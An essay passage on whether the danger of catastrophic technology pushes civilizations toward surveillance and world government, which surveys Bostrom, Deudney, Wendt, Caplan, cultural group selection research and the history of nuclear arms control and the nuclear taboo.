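To stop individuals, an authority has to notice what they are doing. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines check that the officers don't abuse their access.

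Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Mistakes could be a bigger problem than money. Bostrom suggests that after attacks had ruined a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Suppose there are 8,000 plotters worldwide and the system catches them all. To stay within that ratio, it could wrongly jail at most 800,000 people, or about one innocent person in 10,000. If it wrongly jailed one in 1,000, eight million innocent people would be in jail.

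The authority might also have to build the system before it knew of any danger. Somebody could publish an easy way to make a weapon and leave governments only hours or days to respond, but the collars and monitoring stations would take years to set up. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but he concedes that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

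Surveillance at home doesn't stop governments from attacking one another. It may make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Bostrom therefore looks to global governance to restrain states. A world authority could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to verify that they had, perhaps keeping its own arsenal in case somebody cheated. Controlling an easily made pathogen would require both policing and global governance, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

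Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He also describes narrower measures that would centralize much less. For instance, laboratories could order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of owning machines that make it.

### Whether danger pushes states to unite

Some political scientists think that dangerous weapons will push states to unite, or at least give them strong reasons to. The best-known argument is that a state protects its people by keeping violence outside its borders, so it has to be large enough to do that given the range and power of the weapons of its time. Gunpowder and artillery favoured larger states, but no state is large enough to keep out nuclear missiles. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney concludes that security now requires a world government based on mutual restraint, because people have to avoid both anarchy among states and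 rule from above.

Nuclear weapons also block the usual route to a larger state. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) explains that states used to form when one group became strong enough to subdue its neighbours, or when several groups faced a common enemy. It is now easy to destroy a rival but much harder to conquer one, and the world as a whole has no outside enemy. He expects either a catastrophic war or an escape from anarchy through increasingly binding restraints on everyone's weapons. He once thought the use of a nuclear weapon would shock states into reform, but he is now less confident and fears it might set off more arms racing and further nuclear attacks.

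Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, accepts much of this but argues that fear of weapons is not enough to create a world state. States that can retaliate may, like the superpowers in the Cold War, prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their independence. Even if a common authority would make them all safer, each may distrust the others too much to disarm first.

Wendt adds a second motive, the desire for recognition. People and groups want others to accept them as having rights, and will sometimes die for it. They can fight for recognition under anarchy, but rivalry keeps making weapons and wars more destructive. He describes five stages. States begin as enemies with no rights against one another. They then accept each other's right to exist, though they still fight limited wars, and later settle all their disputes peacefully. Because an aggressor might still appear, they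 go on to promise to defend one another. Finally, they create a world state to enforce those promises, since other states aren't safe from a great power that can withdraw its promise. Wendt guesses this will take 100 to 200 years.

As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has about 200 today. But if Deudney is right that nuclear weapons now prevent conquest, this trend is weak evidence for a final merger into one state, because many of the earlier mergers happened by conquest. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt leaves too little to human choice.

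A more basic difficulty is that Wendt expects the world to recover from every setback, which it could not do if weapons killed everyone. He argues that even if the Axis powers had won the Second World War, the conquered peoples would eventually have broken away or gained equal rights, but this assumes that some of them would have survived. He accepts that an asteroid could interrupt the process of unification, but increasingly destructive war is part of that process. Without the assumption of recovery, his theory supports only the weaker claim that civilizations tend to unite if they last long enough. Selection by survival could still make unity common among old civilizations if divided ones destroy themselves more often.

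Wendt and Deudney disagree about who should control force. Wendt thinks the system will remain unstable until a world state has a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, because otherwise a great power could go rogue. Deudney fears that such a state could kill its own citizens and that nobody could stop it. But he argues that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so people could build one without the armed forces that make ordinary states dangerous.

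Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, sides with Wendt. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so a regime would need strong powers of inspection and enforcement to guarantee their absence, whatever its founders intended. Craig also argues that only the United States could lead the liberal order Deudney prefers, and that Russia and China would refuse to join. Its members would then have to stay armed against them, much as they are now. This is a strong objection to the politics of Deudney's plan, but it also applies to a world state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that nuclear states feel too threatened to disarm and that nobody can force them to.

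The two men also differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Wendt's world state could leave culture and the economy to its members, use national armies and have no single leader. He says a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would count as a world state.

### Errors, tyranny and the road to unification

When one country among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and more successful countries can serve as examples. *What is a Singleton?* points out that none of these remedies would be available inside a bad singleton. If a world authority approved a fatal experiment or banned a medicine that everyone later needed, there would be no independent country that had chosen differently.

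A tyranny might also be permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that past totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or because a new leader relaxed control. A world government would face no foreign armies, and it might also manage succession better. On his blog, Econlib (2005), Caplan explains that a totalitarian state with free neighbours falls behind its rivals if it isolates its future leaders, but if it doesn't, those leaders see how other people live and may lose faith in the system. A world government would have no neighbours, so it wouldn't face this choice. Caplan therefore regards movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that helps a regime control its succession as the main technological danger.

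Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, estimates a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, and he repeated the figure on Econlib (2008). He calls this figure a guess, and it covers futures in which no world government forms. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, estimates that if a world government already existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be "far less than 50%". He still thinks the risk is high enough to weigh against creating one. In the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government*, he adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet".

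Trying to unite the world could start the war that unity is meant to prevent. Craig considers a plan in which the United States becomes so superior in nuclear weapons and missile defence that it can tell its rivals to join or face defeat. The plan might end the danger for good if it worked, but he warns that it would carry a tremendous risk of nuclear war. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes a past demand to wage war on the Soviet Union as having "a perverse logic". Even Wendt acknowledges that people who believe a world state is inevitable might use that belief to justify attacking those who resist.

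### Nine states compared with one authority

To see how these risks trade off, suppose again that each of nine states has a 0.1% chance per year of destroying civilization, for a combined hazard rate of 0.9%. A single authority has the same 0.1% chance as any one state, but it also has a 0.2% chance per year of becoming a permanent tyranny, or about 18% over a century. In this example, becoming a tyranny does not change the authority's chance of destroying civilization.

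| Years | Nine states: civilization survives | One authority: survives and is free | One authority: survives as a tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 74% | 16% |
| 500 | 1.1% | 22% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 32% |

With these numbers, even someone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction should prefer the single authority, because its two bad outcomes together have a rate of 0.3% a year, compared with 0.9% for the nine states. The risk of tyranny would have to exceed 0.8% a year to make the nine states preferable. If treaties cut each state's risk by two-thirds, the nine states would match the authority's chance of remaining free. Deudney's approach could therefore be the better choice without making war impossible.

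The answer also depends on how long the danger lasts and how risky it is to unify. If the danger will pass in 20 years, unifying improves the odds of surviving in freedom only if it has less than an 11% chance of causing a fatal war. If the danger will last a century, that limit rises to 45%. A civilization that expects to develop a good defence soon therefore has much less reason to risk unifying.

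Selection by survival gives a less comforting result, because a tyranny counts as a survivor. Suppose half of all civilizations unite safely at the start and half remain divided among nine states. After 500 years, united civilizations outnumber divided ones by 55 to one, and about 62% of all survivors are tyrannies. Tyranny gives no extra protection in this example, but it becomes common because civilizations that enter it never leave. If tyrannies instead collapsed into freer governments about once a century, they would make up only about 17% of the united survivors. The result therefore depends far more on Caplan's argument about succession than on a small change in the risk of war.

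### Penalties without a ruler

Companies and countries can penalize one another without a central authority. The entrepreneur Kristian Rönn, author of *The Darwinian Trap*, proposes reputation systems that would penalize harmful conduct, to counter what he calls "Darwinian demons", selection pressures that reward agents for harming others. For example, a laboratory that gained customers by neglecting safety could lose even more customers because of its bad reputation.

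In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), a podcast interview, Rönn describes something similar in climate policy. International agreements have no real means of enforcement, he says, but companies that must cut their emissions put pressure on their suppliers, including those in other countries. On average about 90% of a company's emissions come from its supply chain, so the pressure can spread far. He still thinks the world is far behind its climate targets.

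A reputation penalty deters a self-interested actor when:

chance of discovery × cost of a bad reputation > gain from the harmful act

If a company could save $10 million by neglecting safety and would lose $50 million in business if its customers found out, the penalty deters neglect when the chance of discovery is above 20%. This may be enough for companies and trading nations, which have a lot of future business to lose. It is less of a deterrent to a powerful state that needs few partners, and doesn't deter a person willing to die to destroy civilization. Reputation could still help indirectly, by giving suppliers a reason to refuse equipment to people they don't trust.

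It could also produce another kind of centralization. If a few organizations decide everyone's reputation, whoever controls them has great power. Even without such organizations, people might all adopt a moral code that tells them to favour others who follow it. *What is a Singleton?* argues that such a code could spread until it was in everyone's interest to obey it, and counts the result as a singleton if the code coordinates the whole society's behaviour. The mechanism would work for a code that forbids a religion as well as for one that forbids dangerous experiments.

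### What kind of ruler survives

Rulers with almost any final values would have reason to outlaw home-made pathogens, and they could all enforce the ban with the same surveillance collars, inspectors and courts. If dangerous technologies favour centralization, the surviving civilizations may therefore have similar institutions without sharing values. A single decision-maker also has no competitors that could replace it if its values became strange, so selection would remove those values only if they made a disaster more likely.

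Wendt's theory suggests how institutions and values might both converge. He argues that a world empire would be unstable because the people it refused to treat as equals would keep trying to break away. If so, the united civilizations that lasted would be those that recognized their members as equals, or at least behaved as if they did. But Wendt concedes that unequal societies have often lasted a long time. His argument depends on rebellions eventually succeeding, and surveillance or AI might prevent them indefinitely. If Caplan is right that a world tyranny could last, survival would do little to favour equality.

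Shared values could also be a cause of centralization rather than a result. *What is a Singleton?* considers the possibility that all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values and therefore form a singleton. An observer who found a united civilization could not tell from its unity alone whether shared values or a conqueror had united it.

The traits that win power may differ from those that keep a world safe. Clearer Thinking's interview with Rönn gives the example of a bad employee who wins promotion by befriending the boss. Conquest could have more serious effects. If a leader in each of 500 civilizations tried to take over the world, with a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of destroying everyone, about 100 civilizations would survive, each ruled by someone who was willing to take that gamble. Those rulers would then control every dangerous laboratory on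 their planets, with the same appetite for risk.

Worlds with reckless rulers would tend to die out over time, but a ruler's caution normally lasts only as long as the ruler. This selection could make caution much more common only if each generation of rulers chose cautious successors, or if laws prevented a reckless ruler from acting alone.

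## What human cultural evolution shows

Human societies are the only ones whose survival anyone can study. Many thousands have disappeared through war, hunger or absorption by their neighbours, and some anthropologists think these losses helped to make people unusually cooperative. Their theory, cultural group selection, holds that a group's customs spread because groups that have them outlast or conquer others, or because other groups copy them. If the theory is right, survival has already changed what human societies are like. But the societies that disappeared had rivals that could replace them, and most of their members usually survived.

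### How a custom spreads between groups

Cultural group selection works only if groups differ. Neighbouring groups stay genetically similar because people who move or marry between them bring their genes with them. The groups' customs can still remain different, because newcomers tend to do what the majority does and locals punish those who don't. If punishing someone does little harm to the punisher and much harm to the person punished, punishment can preserve almost any custom, useful or not.

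Suppose a custom helps the group but costs the people who follow it, like a duty to fight in its wars. Let F be the share of all variation in the custom that lies between groups instead of within them. Selection favours the custom when:

benefit to the group ÷ cost to the individual > (1 − F) ÷ F

The benefit must be more than 99 times the loss if F is 1%, and more than nine times if F is 10%. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared how much neighbouring countries differed in their answers to an international survey of values with how much they differed genetically. F was roughly ten times as high for culture as for genes, so selection can promote sacrifice for a large group of strangers much more easily through customs than through genes.

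A custom can spread when groups that have it grow, split and replace other groups, when outsiders imitate it, or when people leave badly run groups for better ones. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates replacement and imitation with local gangs of lobster fishers. Fishers in other gangs can tell from a boat's antenna that it has a radio, so they can copy the idea. Nobody outside a gang sees its bookkeeping, so a good system might spread only because gangs without one fail.

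The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that imitation and migration are decisions by individuals and involve no selection in the biological sense. Civilizations that have never met can't imitate or join one another, which leaves only survival. Survival is also less powerful among them than in human history, because successful civilizations don't divide and fill the places of those that failed, as successful human groups do.

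Some customs last long enough for differences in which societies survive to make them much more common. Robert Walker and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the history of the Tupi-speaking peoples of South America and usually found fewer than five changes per cultural domain in 10,000 years. But these were customs of small societies, and a modern government can reverse its policy on dangerous research within a day.

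### How fast groups died out in New Guinea

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used ethnographers' records to estimate how often groups in New Guinea disappeared. By their figures, which Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, 18% of clans among the Mae Enga, a highland people, died out per 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a custom that benefited groups could spread to most groups in a region within 500 to 1,000 years.

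A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose clans without the custom die out at the median rate, clans with it never do, and the surviving clans divide to fill the vacant land. The custom would then spread from 10% of clans to 90% in about 600 years. If it only halved the extinction rate, this would take about 1,150 years. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a lower extinction rate of 10% per generation. At that rate, even a custom that gave complete protection would take more than 1,000 years to spread that far.

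The custom's share would rise just as fast if nobody filled the vacant land, because the survival formula is used to calculate that share among surviving clans only. But about 11% of the original clans would remain after 600 years, whereas in New Guinea the land stayed full.

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) explain that most members of a defeated clan survived its extinction, fled and joined other groups. They add that the New Guinea records contain little information about which customs this process favoured. The 500 to 1,000 years is therefore an estimate of how quickly a useful custom could have spread, and nobody observed one spreading.

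Turchin doubts that the fighting changed customs much. Clans mostly fought neighbours from their own ethnic and linguistic group, and one such group rarely eliminated another. He cites the survival of more than 1,000 languages on the island as evidence. When the winners live much as the losers did, F is small and even constant warfare does little to select among customs.

The Nuer and Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan, are a better-documented case. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the 19th and early 20th centuries and absorbed many Dinka. Richerson and colleagues summarize research by the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who traced the Nuer's success partly to their rules about bridewealth, the cattle a groom's family gives the bride's. These rules helped the Nuer maintain larger tribes, which could field more fighters. The rules could have had this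 effect even if nobody who followed them cared about the size of the army.

### War and the growth of large states

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested the idea that war between larger societies led people to live in states of millions, a change that fighting between clans can't explain. They simulated Africa, Europe and Asia as a grid of 100-kilometre squares, and each farming square began as an independent society.

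Each square could acquire "ultrasocial traits", Turchin and colleagues' term for norms and institutions that help very large groups cooperate. Their examples include trust in people of other ethnic groups, professional bureaucracies and formal education. The traits were burdensome to maintain, so squares lost them far more often than they gained them. But a society with more squares or more ultrasocial traits was more likely to win its wars, and a conquered square sometimes adopted its conqueror's traits. Adoption became more likely as military technology, such as chariots and cavalry, spread from the Eurasian steppe, and was less likely in mountains.

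The researchers compared the simulation with maps of real states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The model explained 65% of the variation in how often each square belonged to such a state. When they left out the spread of military technology, the model explained only 16%.

This is a very good fit for such a simple model, but the maps show only where large states were. The ultrasocial traits exist only inside the simulation, so the comparison can't confirm that cooperation was why some states beat others. The test used 7,941 data points, one for each of 2,647 squares in each of three periods. Neighbouring squares often belonged to the same empire, so these points provide much less evidence than 7,941 independent ones would.

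*Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) used statistics instead of a simulation. It found that large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer. It, too, used nearness to the steppe as a proxy for intense warfare, though nearness could also have affected trade and migration.

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared war with other explanations in a broader test, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat, a database of past societies, to study 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and AD 1900. The 17 possible causes they considered included irrigation, markets, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. They tested more than 100,000 combinations to see how well conditions in one century predicted a society's size, hierarchy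 and government in the next.

Military technology and agriculture were the best-supported explanations. The best single predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. The range of other military technologies, the productivity of farming, and how long people had farmed were also predictive. The remaining explanations received no consistent support.

Some objections concern how the database measures war. It records weapons and defences, not battles or deaths, and a large state with a capable government can afford better weapons. Turchin and colleagues answer that their measure correlates at more than 0.9 with a separate measure of the intensity of warfare. Predicting each century from the one before also makes it less likely that large states caused the better weapons, but it can't rule out a third factor that encouraged both.

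Gaps in the historical record are another problem. In 2019 a Seshat team reported in *Nature* that belief in moralizing gods appeared after societies became large. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on treating missing evidence about such beliefs as evidence that people did not hold them, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. The 2022 study instead fills gaps with a range of statistical estimates. This is better because it allows for uncertainty, but it can't recover lost facts. There are also few independent checks. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used Seshat.

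War probably helped to build large states, but this is weaker evidence about values. A state that fields a million soldiers might rely on loyalty, pay or shooting deserters. War hasn't always favoured concentrated power, either. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies have been more likely than other states to win their wars, partly because their leaders are more careful about which wars they fight.

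Geography also affects how centralized a civilization becomes. *Spread of the cycles* attributes China's early and lasting unity partly to a large core of productive land in the north, whereas mountains and other barriers divide Europe's best farmland. If two planets differed in the same way, one might be much more centralized than the other when it invented nuclear weapons, for reasons unrelated to the danger of those weapons.

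### What danger does to attitudes

Danger can also change the people who live through it. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Michal Bauer and colleagues (2016) brought together nearly 20 studies with evidence from more than 40 countries. People who experienced more wartime violence tended to take part in more community groups and behave more generously in experiments, sometimes years later, though the average effects were modest.

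This generosity may be limited to people's own group. In an earlier study, Bauer and others asked people in Georgia and Sierra Leone to divide rewards with anonymous partners. Those most affected by war between the ages of about 7 and 20 shared more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. Later research also casts doubt on the general finding. In a 2023 literature review, Charlotte Fiedler concluded that most studies now suggest that war damages social cohesion, particularly trust.

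Threats may also make societies stricter. Michele Gelfand and colleagues (2011) surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations about how many social rules they had to follow and how others reacted when somebody broke one. They called nations with strong norms and little tolerance for deviance "tight" and the others "loose". Pakistan was the tightest nation in the sample and Ukraine the loosest.

After controlling for national wealth, tightness correlated with past territorial threats (0.41) and vulnerability to natural disasters (0.47). A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the differences in tightness between nations. With only 33 nations, the true correlation could plausibly be from just under 0.1 to about 0.65. The estimate is even less certain because neighbouring nations share much of their history.

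Joshua Jackson, Gelfand and Carol Ember found a similar association in 2020 among 86 non-industrial societies. But Giulia Andrighetto and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern when they surveyed 30,431 people in 43 countries before Covid-19 and in its early stages. Norms about washing hands became stronger, while overall tightness fell slightly and most other norms hardly changed.

Both findings could be right if norms take generations to respond to danger. A civilization might then become stricter under a threat that lasted for centuries, while a near-disaster would mostly change the rules about whatever had nearly caused it. Strictness also doesn't guarantee safety, because a tight society that can enforce a rule against dangerous experiments can also punish an engineer for questioning whether an experiment is safe.

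### Loyalty to insiders and hostility to outsiders

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, suggest why people might be generous only to their own group. In their simulation, people are either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or parochial (hostile to them). Tolerant people profit from trade with other groups. Parochial altruists fight for their own group at a risk to themselves, and groups with more of them tend to win wars and replace the losers.

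Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. Altruists make sacrifices for others, and parochial people lose the benefits of trade. But people with both traits start wars and win them. Over thousands of simulated generations, the population was usually in one of two states. Either most people were selfish and tolerant and the groups traded in peace, or most were altruistic and parochial and war was common.

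The model covers genetic selection in small groups, which could support war only among groups of up to a few dozen people. Customs can produce a similar pattern on a larger scale. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd found that cattle raids by the Turkana of northern Kenya, who have no central leaders, involved an average of 315 men, most of them not close relatives. Peers punish cowardice. Turkana men strongly approved of warriors who raided another ethnic group and strongly disapproved of those who raided another Turkana territory, although their own territory would have gained cattle either way.

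People can be loyal to their own group without hating others. In 2014 Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined the results of many experiments and found that people cooperate somewhat more with insiders than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation. This seemed to come more from favouring insiders than from wishing outsiders harm. Favouritism is still dangerous when two groups each have weapons that could destroy everyone, because each may accept a risk to the other that it would not accept for itself.

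The same problem could make disasters a poor route to global cooperation. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik argues that pandemics, financial collapse and similar disasters would make war more likely, and that war encourages countries to develop technology quickly, take risks and distrust one another. His main evidence is that the American, Soviet, Indian, Pakistani and Israeli nuclear weapons programmes all grew out of international conflicts. He worries that such a world would race to build advanced AI instead of agreeing on how to build it safely.

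Tomasik also considers the opposite possibility, that a shared danger brings rivals together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp became friendlier after they had to solve shared problems. The United Nations likewise grew out of the Second World War. But he thinks wars usually lead to more wars, and notes that the Second World War would not have happened without the First.

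Adults set the problems for the boys at Robbers Cave and made sure nobody was seriously hurt. After a real catastrophe, countries might blame each other for it, and their governments might disagree about whether the danger was over. Tomasik's argument is strongest for disasters that somebody caused. A natural pandemic gives people less reason for revenge, though they may still compete for medicine and food.

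Tomasik also discusses Simon Knutsson's suggestion that any population that recovers from near-extinction and then settles space must have learned to cooperate, and so would probably be more peaceful than we are. He replies that it might instead have controlled its internal conflicts through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty that excluded outsiders. Human history supports this reply. The Turkana have very little violence among themselves, but raids between ethnic groups cause about half of all deaths among Turkana men.

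### A single population with no rivals

This history may describe the traits civilizations have when they enter their most dangerous period. If other intelligent species also formed large societies through war, many would have strong group loyalty, capable governments and a habit of investing in weapons by the time they could destroy themselves. That would be a kind of partial convergence, but some of the shared traits would increase the danger. A willingness to attack first, which can win territory for a kingdom with spears, could kill everybody in a conflict between two states with large nuclear arsenals.

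Selection between groups also can't produce planet-wide cooperation in the way it produced cooperation within tribes and states. If humanity is the group, it has no other groups on Earth to differ from. F is then zero, so no benefit to the group is large enough for a custom to spread if it puts the individuals who follow it at a disadvantage. Humanity couldn't wait for selection at the rates found in New Guinea either, because a single population that faced a 16.7% chance of extinction per generation would have less than a 3% chance of lasting 500 years.

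In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions*, Timothy Waring and colleagues (2024) propose that competition has long favoured larger groups with more control over their environments, and that this success eventually caused global environmental damage. Repairing it probably requires traits shared by the whole world, such as legal and technical systems, but they estimate that humanity lacks the population structure to evolve them. Competition between nations may also work against such systems, because a nation that exploits a shared resource can gain an advantage over one that conserves it.

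Waring and colleagues write about the environment, but their reasoning applies equally to engineered pathogens and nuclear war. They do not think the situation is hopeless, and they call for people to change how culture evolves. People can adopt a rule because they expect it to help, before groups without it die out. Selection among nations can even favour global cooperation if the nations that cooperate can deny the others something valuable, as the ozone treaty did with its trade restrictions.

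Selection could still occur among civilizations on different planets, since it needs no contact between them. But Lenton and colleagues judge selection through persistence alone too slow to explain recent cultural change, plausibly because it can't combine useful innovations from different systems. Human societies borrowed each other's crops, laws and alphabets, but a civilization couldn't learn how to monitor laboratories safely from another it had never heard of.

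Hanson has a related worry about a single world culture. In essays since 2024, including *Beware Cultural Drift*, he argues that cultural evolution keeps customs useful only if there are many cultures, unsuccessful ones fail often enough, and customs do not change too quickly from within. He thinks all three conditions have weakened. Peasant cultures merged into national ones, and national elites now resemble one another across much of the world. Famine, plague and conquest eliminate fewer cultures than before, while activists and fashions change norms faster. He therefore expects shared norms to drift in harmful directions, and he cites falling birth rates as an example.

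Hanson's argument doesn't imply that norms about dangerous technology will get worse. The forces that change a culture from within include public fear, scientific advice and moral argument, all of which may make people more careful. The old selection pressures also rewarded conquest, so a world where they are weaker could be safer. And people who share a culture may find it easier to agree on rules.

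Societies that have all agreed on the same rules will find it hard to discover when those rules are wrong. When one of a hundred separate societies stops guarding against famine, its neighbours can see what happens and keep their granaries. But if the whole world gradually relaxes its rules on engineered pathogens, perhaps because two generations have passed without an accident, no other society on Earth will be left to show, by surviving, that the rules were worth keeping.

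## What the nuclear era shows

Since the 1950s, governments have had enough nuclear weapons to devastate civilization. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The long record of how governments have handled these weapons can show whether people cooperated, showed restraint and centralized control, why they did so, and whether this had much to do with their survival. It can't show selection among civilizations, because it covers only one planet.

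Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, list nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They estimate that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

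### Cooperation by treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed protests about the effects of nuclear testing on health and the environment. It banned tests above ground, under water and in space, but the nuclear states went on testing underground (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it and produced much less fallout without giving up new weapons. France and China did not sign, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

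The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) puts the number of past explosions at more than 2,000, over half of them American. The treaty has 188 signatures, and no state is openly violating it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since 1996, but none had signed. The ban was a minor constraint on the United States, which had already learned a great deal from a thousand tests, but a major one on any country that still had to develop a reliable bomb.

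The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not legally in force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it. Until it is in force, inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site. The United States alleges that China conducted a very small test in June 2020. The monitoring data are inconclusive, but President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Players in the collective-risk experiments behaved similarly when they doubted that others would contribute.

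Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five that had tested one before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine countries have it today, far fewer than he feared. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counts about 30 states that have at least explored building nuclear weapons, ten of which succeeded. South Africa is the only one of the ten to have given them up, dismantling six bombs around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, although Moscow had kept control over launching them.

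About 20 states began pursuing nuclear weapons and then stopped. Sweden dropped an advanced programme in the 1960s, partly because of public opposition and partly because of the cost. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. Libya stopped because it wanted relief from sanctions, and Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981. Moral objections may have mattered in some of these decisions, but threats, incentives and alliances could account for most of them.

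The treaty's members now struggle to agree on anything new. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the third consecutive review conference to end without an agreed document. American delegates insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

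Arms reductions, apparently the greatest success of the nuclear era, probably did more to limit how bad a war could be than to make one less likely, because they left Russia and the United States able to destroy each other. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, and the total has since fallen by over 80%. Kristensen and Korda find that it is still falling only because the two countries are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025.

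New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the main limits while the two sides worked on a new agreement. The American government wanted China included, but by December it had not begun negotiations with either Russia or China. On 19 November the leaders of all three countries met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated their governments' 2022 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

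It is too early to know how the expiry has affected arsenals, because Kristensen and Korda's estimates describe the month before it. They do report that the expiry immediately ended the two countries' official declarations of their forces. In the experiments on collective risk, people cooperated less when they knew less about what was needed, and a government that has to guess at its rival's forces may well build more of its own.

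### Restraint and the nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the best-known moral explanation of why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) she examines American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. Fear of retaliation seems too weak to explain all of these decisions, particularly those in the Gulf War, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. She argues that leaders came to think using the bomb was wrong, or at least knew that other people would think so.

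Those two motives have different implications for the argument about survivors. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. They did not share the taboo, but they treated it as an obstacle. A norm can therefore restrain a leader who rejects it, through the incentives that other people's values create for him.

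The main competing explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons is that they have limited military value. In a 1967 study for the American government, a group of physicists including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg argued on military grounds that tactical nuclear weapons would achieve little against scattered troops in Vietnam, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side obtained some too. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to describe non-use as a tradition, which leaders keep up largely because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent.

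A taboo should hold even when breaking it would be useful. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested whether the nuclear taboo does by giving Americans a scenario modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can invade, losing about 20,000 more troops, or try to end the war by attacking an Iranian city. Depending on the version, the attack is a nuclear strike that kills either 100,000 or two million civilians, or a conventional bombing that kills 100,000.

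Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017) reports that respondents preferred invading Iran to a strike only when the strike would kill two million people. In every version of the scenario, at least 59% would have supported the president's decision to attack, whether or not it was their first choice. Another group could also choose to end the war without a strike or an invasion, through a peace deal that left Iran's leader as a spiritual figure without political power. The deal attracted 41.1%, but 40.3% still preferred to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon. That suggests a wish for revenge as well as a wish to save soldiers.

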